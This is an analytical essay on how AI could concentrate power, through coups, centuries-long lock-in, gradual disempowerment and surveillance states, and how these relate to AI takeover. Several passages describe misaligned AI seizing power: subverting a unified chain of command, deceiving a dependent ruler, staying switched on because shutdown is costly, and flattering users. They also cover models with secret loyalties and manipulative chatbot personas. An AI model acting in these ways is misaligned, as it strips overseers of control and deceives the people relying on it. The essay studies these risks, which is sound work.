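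Recent disputes suggest that when software does the work, the company supplying it might refuse an order. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military unit, after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department replied that it wanted to do neither, but that a supplier shouldn't set limits for the armed forces. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar protections.

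A company can therefore do some of what a reluctant soldier does, if it knows how its customer is using the product. But a government can punish the company or find another supplier. Davidson and colleagues propose that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. That would limit the damage from a secret loyalty in any one model, but it would also make it easier to replace a provider that refused an order. Their other proposals include auditing models for secret loyalties, giving several parties access to the strongest systems, and agreeing on rules for how governments may use them. These seem more useful against a president, as long as someone other than the president enforces them.

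A plotter also has to trust the AI. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that using AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take that power, because few humans would be left to control it. Even an AI that wouldn't seize power might fail at a critical moment, and nobody can fully rehearse a coup. These risks should deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a considerable risk of being killed.

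### Could a regime keep the same goals for centuries?

Most of the methods described so far would help a group hold power for years or decades. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could make an institution's goals last for millions of years, or even trillions. They claim that this would be technically possible, but don't say that anyone will do it, and the goals need not be tyrannical.

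They begin with the hard-to-dispute premise that people can preserve digital information almost perfectly by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error in a particular place before the next check, a majority vote gets that place wrong only about 0.03% of the time. Adding more copies makes an error much less likely.

But preserving the words of a goal doesn't preserve its meaning. Judges have changed what constitutions require without changing the text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest that a regime could also preserve an interpreter, either an AI that understands the founders' intentions or perhaps a detailed computer simulation of a founder's brain. Officials could then put new questions to something very like the founder centuries after the founder's death. It is much less certain that such a simulation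 is possible than that people can store a file, but an AI might be good enough without one.

The institution then needs AI that will faithfully carry out the goals, which means solving misalignment to a very high standard. Human bureaucracies drift because staff retire and their replacements have different ideas. An AI bureaucracy could reload its original software whenever it began to drift, and could have many copies check one another's decisions. But copies of one model may share a flaw and all approve the same mistake. Frequent resets could also prevent the system from learning, and a regime that lasts a thousand years will meet many situations its founders never imagined. The most plausible version lets the AI learn facts but not change its goals, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee that in a powerful system.

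Finally, the institution must be able to survive any outside threat. It could spread its computers widely to survive earthquakes and other disasters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that it begins with the support of most of the world's economic and military power, and that it can defend itself. Their argument depends heavily on this assumption, because it removes foreign rivals at the start.

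Together, these premises deal with most of the ways autocracies have ended. The founders' deaths matter less, successors can't quietly change the goals, and the staff neither rebel nor retire. But permanent rule would still require extraordinary reliability. If a regime has a constant 1% chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 23,000. An even chance of lasting that long requires an annual risk of about 0.07%, and an even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of about one in 1.4 million. Advocates of the argument can reply that the risk would fall as the regime removed its remaining weaknesses, but the fall would have to be very large.

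Holden Karnofsky, who has made a similar argument, listed this as one of the two weakest points in his case for the importance of this century. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called his main discussion of societies that remain stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy". *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats even the totalitarian version as a lower priority than the greatest dangers because it would take "multiple unlikely steps". A regime would have to dominate a large part of the world and then entrench itself there.

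Predictions of permanent rule also have a poor record. Hitler predicted that his Reich would last a thousand years, but it lasted less than thirteen. In 1979 the political scientist Jeane Kirkpatrick wrote that the century's history gave no grounds for expecting radical totalitarian regimes to transform themselves. Ten years later, Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Predictions of collapse have done badly too. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the Communist Party would fall in about ten years, but it still governs China.

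Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could fairly answer that every regime in this record depended on people who aged, argued and changed their minds. The record is therefore weaker evidence against their view, but they also have no historical example to support it. A regime that lasted 80 years would be long enough to be a disaster for its citizens, and it would require none of the more speculative premises.

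### Rival states and a world government

Foreign countries threaten an autocracy even when they don't invade it. Caplan thinks the existence of freer, richer societies was probably the main reason new totalitarian leaders moderated their predecessors' policies. Senior officials were the most likely to see those societies for themselves, and many lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it then can't borrow foreign ideas and gradually falls behind. Eventually its neighbours may be able to remove it at little risk.

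AI could weaken this dilemma by letting a closed country do more of its own research. Beraja and colleagues found that contracts motivated by political control also led to more commercial software, which is slight evidence for this possibility. But China's AI companies were trading with the rest of the world, so their success is weak evidence of what a closed country could achieve. A closed country might also get its AI by copying foreign models, and would then still depend on the outside world.

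Nick Bostrom suggested in a 2006 paper that a country with a large lead in AI might instead conquer its rivals. Caplan replied in the chapter that modern communications made it highly implausible that one country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough to reorganise world politics. Leaks spread ideas quickly, but rivals would still need time to get the factories and computers to use them, so it also matters here whether a six-month lead is decisive, as the previous section asked. If rivals keep up, they make a permanent world regime much less likely, but they don't prevent a controlled society within any one country, particularly if every major power has become one.

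That last possibility is close to Orwell's world of three totalitarian empires. Caplan thinks it would be more stable than the twentieth century was, because none of the empires would make the others look bad. He considers a single world government the most dangerous political development, because no free country would remain outside it and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

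Caplan estimated the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and then last for at least another 1,000:

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
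| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

He admitted that these were guesses, offered mainly to make his views clear. In them, the risk depends heavily on political unification. If the last two rows were the only possible futures, his overall 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world government. The figure could be lower, because futures with a few large states would account for some of the risk. Ilya Somin, who shares his concern, guessed on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that even if a world government were established, the chance of global totalitarianism within the next century or two would be "far less than 50%".

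Caplan was especially worried that exaggerated fears of another catastrophe would persuade people to create a world government. Totalitarian movements generally hold that the world faces a terrible danger that only great sacrifices can avert. His main example was extreme pessimism about the environment, but fear of AI could be used similarly. An international agency with the power to inspect every data centre and shut down any model could prevent an AI takeover, but anyone who captured the agency would have much of what they needed to prevent a revolution. A world government would probably begin democratically, but Caplan worries that it could later stop being democratic and people would have nowhere else to go.

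The sociologist James Hughes (2008) took the opposite view in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*. He told researchers of catastrophic risks that they had a strong libertarian bias, and that anarchy has dangers as well as government. Caplan partly agrees. He accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people overestimate how often that is the case.

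Caplan's remedy is to let individuals use new technology freely while watching governments closely. That works better for his example of parents choosing their children's genes than for an AI that could help one person make a pathogen. But preventing such misuse doesn't require a single government. By his estimate, moving from many countries to one raises the risk of a thousand-year tyranny by about 25 percentage points. Anyone who accepts that estimate should support a single government only if it would reduce some other danger by a very large amount, and only after finding out how much of that reduction independent countries could achieve through treaties and mutual inspection.

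## Could societies degrade without anyone seizing power?

Societies could also lose control of their own affairs without anyone seizing power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that governments, markets and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. AI could gradually remove that need, even if it never improved suddenly and no AI plotted against people. They think people could permanently lose power, and might even go extinct if they eventually couldn't get enough food or land.

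### How institutions could stop needing people

People influence large institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a shop. They also have influence because institutions need them. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to educate its citizens and keep them healthy, whatever its ministers think of them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that being needed matters more than voting or striking, and that people underrate it because no society has ever been without it.

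In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and most consumers get their money by working. A coffee chain, for example, needs people both to buy its coffee and to make it. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages, and households would have less money to influence what companies produce. Companies would still have strong reasons to switch, because they can copy an AI cheaply, run it around the clock, and avoid payroll taxes and minimum wages. A firm that kept its human staff on principle would risk losing customers to one that switched. Skills might decline even before AI replaced workers, since few students would train for a job they expected AI to take.

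Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may get richer while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Wages could be a poor warning of either, because in a simple model in the paper they rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. They presumably rise because automating some tasks makes the remaining human ones more valuable.

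The argument about the state rests largely on money and force. Suppose a government considers a crackdown that would make its citizens 20% less productive. If taxes on their work supply 80% of its revenue, the crackdown costs it 16% of its budget. If taxes on AI companies have replaced most of that revenue and citizens' work supplies only 10%, the crackdown costs 2%. Automating the police and army would also remove the risk that officers and soldiers refuse orders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup, because ministries might automate just to save money. AI could also draft laws too complicated for citizens to follow without AI's help.

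Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to *rentier states*, which live on oil or similar income and can afford to ignore their citizens more. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one for more than half a century since. This suggests that institutions built while a government depended on its people can outlast some of that dependence. (Norway still needs its workers, so it tests only part of the argument.)

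Culture is a less obvious case. Some ideas and customs harm the people who hold them, but a belief that ruined every community that adopted it would have no one left to spread it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and discussed most of what people read, a harmful idea could keep spreading even as its human followers suffered. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 and did little harm itself. News stories and posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

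Kulveit and colleagues think that using one institution to correct another would often just move the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, nobody would have to be poor, but citizens would depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies could also spend their AI profits on lobbying and advertising to win looser rules, which would increase those profits. Tobacco companies once used the same tactics.

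How far this would go depends on how strongly each loss of influence causes the next, which the paper doesn't estimate. If every loss caused a further loss half as large, the total would level off at twice the original loss (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). The total would grow without limit only if each loss caused another at least as large. Evidence that the economy, culture and the state affect one another is therefore not enough to show that people would lose all influence.

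### Christiano's earlier version

As early as 2019, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described an AI catastrophe with no decisive moment in *What failure looks like*. He began with the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test thousands of messages to find which ones persuade people to vote for its candidate. Helping people work out whether they should is much harder, because it is hard to measure whether they decided well.

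Christiano expected AI to widen this gap. Police forces might use it to reduce complaints about crime by hiding their failures and intimidating people. Advisers might persuade investors that their money was changing the world when it wasn't. People would correct the worst of these failures for a while, until the system became too complicated to understand. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". He thought people might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time.

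His account relies more on misalignment than Kulveit and colleagues' does. He described what might happen if developers failed to make AI that tries to do what people want. Kulveit and colleagues think AI that follows instructions could still do the damage, because competing firms and governments would be giving the instructions.

On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano explained why people might be unable to reverse course. Once they had delegated their work to AIs equivalent to 100 billion employees, they would have nobody else to do it. Counting the AIs, almost everyone doing anything in the world would also oppose the reversal.

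### Domestication

The Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, an essay from a free-market research institute, describes a milder scenario in which AI domesticates people as people domesticated wolves. A clever AI would realise it needed humans to pay for its servers and replace broken cooling fans, so it would reward those who helped it. Most people would enjoy safe robotaxis, personal tutors and less crime. A growing minority, including felons, dissidents and their families, would be on lists that barred them from flying and using banks.

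The essay is most convincing about why people wouldn't give up AI. It compares AI to the American motorways that destroyed city neighbourhoods. Federal money is available to remove the worst of these motorways, but too many people now depend on them. Road accidents killed more than 350,000 Americans in a decade, and almost nobody wants to close the roads. Similarly, people might tolerate a harmful AI if the harm fell mostly on others.

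The comparison with dogs is less comforting, because most pet dogs live well but their owners decide where they live and whether they breed. Domesticated humans could be permanently disempowered in the same way, however pleasant their lives. The essay's case against extinction, like RAND's point about maintenance, holds only until robots can do the repairs.

### Would property, votes and honest advice protect people?

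In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, disputes that people would lose influence if they lost their wages. He argues that if nobody earned wages, all income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies might drive their pay down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the money to humans. People would still do most of the spending, so they would still decide which products, films and ideas succeeded.

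This is a good reply to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose its influence, but most people should find little comfort in it. Davidson accepts that only a small fraction of people would own much. According to Yam News (2026), a Taiwanese site, the richest 10% of American households hold nearly three-quarters of the country's wealth, and the poorer half hold 2%. Even the rich might not be safe, because they would depend on courts and police to protect their property and would have to pick the right investments during an economic upheaval. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs.

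Votes could protect people who own very little. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and often receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet governments tend to treat them well, largely because they vote. This suggests that governments don't look after only the people they need. However, pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and an election matters only if officials and soldiers respect the result. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that people are represented because they pay taxes. He thinks ordinary people's limited influence rests on what they could do if the government ignored them, including refusing to work. If he is right, their votes would be worth less once nobody needed their labour.

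Davidson also thinks people would probably notice the problem and coordinate a response. If developers had solved alignment, presidents and company heads could ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where their choices were leading. These leaders would have strong reason to avoid losing power themselves, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

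Yet he also worked out how it could happen, and found the scenario more convincing than he had expected. About 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms compete for customers, who prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. The people who hand the most control to their AIs get ahead, then adopt beliefs that justify doing so, such as that an AI's own projects are as good a use of resources as anyone else's. Truthful assistants are still on sale, but most people don't want them. This weakens his reply considerably, since honest advice protects only people who ask for it and follow it.

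### Slow change and political resistance

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the premise that AI will take over most human roles. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products with it, and users have to reorganise their work around those products. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control even when AI is far more advanced, and a growing share of jobs to consist of supervising it. They present this as a worldview and don't try to answer every objection.

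Their position in November 2026 puts more weight on how much could change because of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects. They also say institutions need serious reform, and call resilience, by which they apparently mean withstanding and recovering from harm, the most neglected defence.

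Kulveit and colleagues already assume that change will be slow. Slowness weakens their argument only if people correct problems faster than new ones build up. Davidson expects this, because people will understand the problems better once they appear and will have AI to help solve them. But each year of adoption also adds people who would lose from a reversal, as happened with the motorways.

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that gradual scenarios leave out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he points out that they include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, as if people would not resist. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them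 better at organising. Countries also have different laws and welfare systems, so Jedlička doubts that they would all decline together.

Jedlička's argument soon gained some support from the American midterm elections of November 2026, which turned partly on a backlash against the rapid construction of AI infrastructure, as Reuters reported in *Fed's Barr* (2026). But the textile workers lost, and Kulveit and colleagues expect countries that hold back to fall behind those that don't. His argument makes a smooth worldwide decline look less likely, but it doesn't show that the people resisting it would win.

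### Is AI making people less skilled?

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from doctors. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

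The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points, so it probably isn't due to chance. But the study wasn't randomised, so the patients examined without AI in the later period may have differed from the earlier ones. Randomised trials have generally found that doctors detect more adenomas while AI is helping them. Patients could therefore be better off overall, as long as the AI keeps working and the doctors who depend on it don't all lose it at once.

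Evidence about writing is weaker. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users couldn't correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. People might be expected to forget sentences a chatbot wrote for them, and this doesn't show that they had become worse at writing. Only 18 people returned for a later session in which they changed tools, too few to say much about lasting effects.

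In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues measured learning more directly in an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4 during mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without AI, but 17% worse in an exam where nobody could use it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers improved practice results by 127% and did not significantly harm exam results.

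The difference between the two versions suggests that how schools use AI matters a great deal, and that AI doesn't necessarily make people less capable. But the larger argument doesn't depend on people losing skills, because they could keep them all and still lose influence if machines were cheaper.

### Workers' falling share of American income

Labour's share of income is a better, though still rough, measure of how much the economy depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues describe it as stable at around 60% of American GDP for over a century. On the measure that Reuters reports, it stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, but fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third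 quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. (The two figures measure different things, so they don't show a fall of three points in one quarter.)

The decline in labour's share of economic output began long before modern chatbots, so they can't explain all of it. International Business Times reported in *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) that economists disagree about how much of the decline reflects weaker bargaining power, automation in general, or changes in how businesses record their income. AI could also reduce labour's share without replacing any workers, by making a few companies extremely profitable.

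Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had so far displaced relatively few workers, but he saw signs that it was replacing people in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced workers. Yam News reports that American employers attributed 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced between January and October to AI, or about 20%. In October they attributed only 1,265 to it. These figures are hard to interpret, because an employer may blame AI rather than admit to poor sales, and announced job cuts don't include young people whom companies never hired.

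The trend would also have to speed up enormously to produce the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear. Labour's share fell from 62.5%, the middle of its old range, to 52.8% over about 25 years, or roughly 0.4 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would take more than 130 years to reach zero. A sudden fall concentrated in the industries that use AI most, followed by workers there losing strikes they would once have won, would be much better evidence for their argument.

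### When would the loss be permanent?

A society can usually recover a lost ability while some people still have it, can teach it and are free to use it. Doctors who have become worse at finding adenomas could practise finding them without AI. But the loss could become lasting if hospitals had relied on AI for forty years, because few doctors might remember how to work without it, and the hospitals might have no spare staff to cover for doctors while they learned.

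Some protections may be particularly hard to regain. In a LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one critic doubted that everyone would lose power, partly because he didn't expect societies to give AIs strong property rights before being confident that the AIs were aligned. But he agreed that if people lost such a safeguard, the feedback the paper describes would make it hard to restore.

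A shock could also turn a reversible decline into a lasting loss. Jedlička discusses a scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which manipulation, surveillance, insecurity and economic disruption slowly weaken a society until a chain of events causes it to collapse irreversibly. Each problem might look manageable before the collapse.

| Area | Signs of a decline that people can still reverse | Signs of a lasting loss |
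|---|---|---|
| Skills | Professionals do worse without AI but improve with practice | Nobody can do the work or check it without AI, and training has stopped |
| Work | Labour's share falls, but strikes still win concessions | A general strike hardly affects production |
| Government | Officials rely on AI advice but sometimes overrule it | A newly elected government orders a change and the systems don't carry it out |
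| Property | AI manages most investments for human owners | AI systems own most capital, and people can't tax or reclaim it |

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws, but they admit it is hard to know what levels would be healthy. Governments could learn more from drills in which a hospital, tax office or power company tried to run for a few days without its AI systems. If the staff managed, even slowly and expensively, the institution could still stop relying on AI. If they couldn't manage at all, it might still be able to retrain them, but only while someone still knew how to do the work.

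## Are controlled and degraded societies an alternative to takeover or a step towards it?

Predictions of an AI takeover and of a controlled or degraded society could both come true, because one could lead to the other. Suppose a controlled society has a 20% chance of arising, and an AI takeover then has a 30% chance of following, compared with 10% in a society that stays free. The total chance of a takeover is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 14%. A controlled society is more likely than a takeover, but it would come first in 43% of takeovers. Someone who feared only a takeover would therefore have a strong reason to oppose dictatorship.

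The opposite is also possible. If a dictator's tight control of AI cut the chance of a takeover to 5%, the total would be 9%, and keeping every society free would raise it slightly, to 10%. The figures are only illustrations, but they show why it matters how each danger affects the other, as well as which is likelier.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI might permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A *decisive* catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by a superintelligence. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to withstand shocks and recover from them, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Ord had more or less excluded the second kind by definition, since he reserved the word "catastrophe" for a single decisive event.

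Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible, and even democratic governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Civilisation could survive any one of these problems. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggle to restore order because years of disinformation have destroyed public trust. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

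A simple model shows how much the earlier damage could matter. Suppose the chance of a shock larger than size *s* in any year is 1/*s*², and a society can withstand shocks up to size 10. Its chance of collapse is then 1% a year, or 26% over 30 years. If gradual harms halve the size of shock it can withstand, the chance rises to 4% a year, or 71% over 30 years, even though shocks are no more frequent.

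One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Most economies recovered from Covid within a few years. The scenario could plausibly lead to a terrible disaster, but it would be existential only if something also prevented rebuilding.

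An AI that had taken control could play that role. The trigger could also be an AI's attempt to seize power, which would more easily succeed if people no longer believed their government's warnings. An accumulative process can therefore make a decisive catastrophe more likely.

### A regime with a single chain of command

Suppose a president finds generals and police chiefs inconvenient and replaces them with AI systems that obey only the president. Before this change, a hostile AI might have had to subvert five independent organisations. With a 30% chance of subverting each, it would have had about a 0.24% chance of subverting all five. If all five now answer to one system, its chance is 30%. The AI might need only to deceive an ageing president who relies on it for information, and the officers who would have refused its orders are gone.

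The regime's AI must have been fairly obedient at first. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that nobody can use AI to establish a dictatorship if it doesn't do what they want. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that dangerous misalignment could first appear in later, more powerful systems. If each new generation of AI had an independent 2% chance of being dangerously misaligned, the chance of at least one such failure over 20 generations would be 33%. Free countries would face the same problem, but they would have journalists, courts and rival companies to notice it. Under a dictator, people are afraid to report bad news, as Caplan observed of totalitarian regimes.

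On the other hand, dictators are used to guarding against betrayal. Saddam Hussein kept several rival security forces so that no single commander could overthrow him, and a ruler could similarly divide power among AI systems from different developers. A regime with no serious competitors could also adopt new models slowly. The risk of capture is probably greatest for a ruler who faces foreign rivals and needs the newest AI before anyone understands it. Marcus's revised estimate rests on a similar combination of a reckless, powerful person and a poorly controlled AI.

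### A society that can't switch its AI off

In a degraded society, few people may still know how to run the hospitals or the electricity grid without AI. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep control if they had other systems to switch to and institutions able to change the arrangement.

Dependence also changes when it makes sense to switch an AI off. Suppose officials suspect that the system running the grid is misaligned. If they are right, leaving it on will kill a million people, and shutting it down will prevent those deaths. The shutdown itself will kill 1,000 people in a society that can run the grid by hand, and 500,000 in one that can't. Officials trying to minimise expected deaths should act in the first society once they are more than 0.1% sure that the system is misaligned, but in the second only once they are more than 50% sure. In the second society, a misaligned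 AI could therefore stay in control without fighting anyone, even if officials were very suspicious of it.

A human owner could exploit the same dependence by threatening to withdraw the system, which would turn a degraded society into a controlled one without a coup.

But dependence doesn't always give the supplier power. Cities have depended on electricity for over a century, and electricity companies don't rule them, because governments can regulate the companies, replace their managers or nationalise them while engineers keep the electricity on. A society that relies on AI would be in a similar position if it could move essential services to another supplier, or back to people, before many of its citizens died.

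### When alignment helps a tyrant

Measures against one of these dangers can increase the other, and alignment may be an example. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that misaligned AI may seize power for its own purposes, while aligned AI may help its users rule everyone else.

They examine two objections to the first half of this argument. The first is that extreme power might give an AI little that moderate power wouldn't. They answer that this depends on the goal, since "have fun tonight" requires only so much power but "maximise pleasure" has no natural limit. The second is that an AI might act from a collection of habits rather than a single overriding goal. They reply that training selects habits that work, and seeking power often works.

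Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that the trade-off depends on how the AI is aligned and who has access to it. They think many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier, though in principle some need not.

One such method might be to train a model to refuse illegal orders from everybody, including its developer. This would make the model much less useful to a plotter. But a government that controlled the training could remove the restriction, and if the model resisted, it would be defying human control, which is a large part of what people fear from misalignment.

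National defence presents a similar problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants AI to help democracies resist autocracies. The Decoder, an AI news site, objected that the company's products could strengthen autocracy at home. Anthropic's model Claude reached classified American networks through partners such as Palantir, which US immigration authorities use to track down migrants.

### Bostrom's case for surveillance

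Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one only by luck. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. If glass, metal and a battery had been enough, governments could not have kept the materials from everyone who wanted to destroy a city.

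The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems.
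- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade, a threshold far short of extinction.

Reducing the number of would-be destroyers wouldn't help much. Bostrom guesses that halving it would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. If the number required is equally likely to fall within any of several powers of ten, halving the number of would-be destroyers matters only when the number required falls within a particular factor-of-two range, which covers about 0.3 of a power of ten. That is 10% of the possibilities if they span three powers of ten, and 5% if they span six.

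Bostrom therefore considers how to change the other two features, through extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. He also imagines that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, 800,000 innocent people would be imprisoned.

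Waiting for a clear threat might not work, since such a system would take years to build and the warning might come only days ahead. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but Bostrom admits that this would make oppression more likely. He also concedes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government.

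In a blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had not yet seen data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that extreme, unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy. The lack of data is a weaker objection for a technology that doesn't exist yet, because a black ball might not follow any earlier trend.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would define "humanity" and decide what threatens it. They fear that in practice a global security elite would do so, within existing international hierarchies. They also distinguish threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A state that takes emergency measures against every risk could remain in a state of emergency indefinitely.

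Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarianism creates people who want to destroy civilisation. Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence, but if the effect is real, Bostrom's system would produce some of the people it was meant to catch. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance, so that the ones that would destroy civilisation can be identified and never developed. The map would have to stay secret, because anyone who wanted to destroy civilisation could use it to choose a technology to pursue.

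Buterin's worry that an AI could capture a surveillance system is especially serious for Bostrom's Panopticon, because AI would be running it from the start. Narrower measures carry much less of this risk. Bostrom himself suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for laboratories, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. Defensive technology such as better air filters requires no surveillance.

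### One AI project or several?

Some people want to merge the West's leading AI projects into one. The simplest safety argument for this is that fewer developers mean fewer chances of a fatal mistake. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of releasing an AI that took over, the total risk would be 23%, compared with 5% for a single project of the same quality. The gain would be smaller if the five used similar methods and so tended to make the same mistakes. A single project would also have no Western competitors to race. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), the project could measure how hard alignment is and halt before a catastrophe if it were not on track.

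Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives reasons to doubt that these benefits would happen. China might respond by merging its own projects, speeding up and trying harder to steal the American models. A US government that had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it politically difficult to pause. Regulation could also reduce racing between separate companies, and such companies sometimes compete to appear safer.

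The effects on power are easier to predict. With one project, no rival company would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty in the project's models. The project would have less commercial reason to sell its best systems, so its leaders could keep them for themselves. It would probably also work more closely with the president. Forethought suggests legal limits and letting other companies sell access to the models. But a government could reverse these policies, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is probably harmful on balance because it concentrates power, though it holds more firmly that nobody should be confident either way.

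According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next for the whole world. It might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

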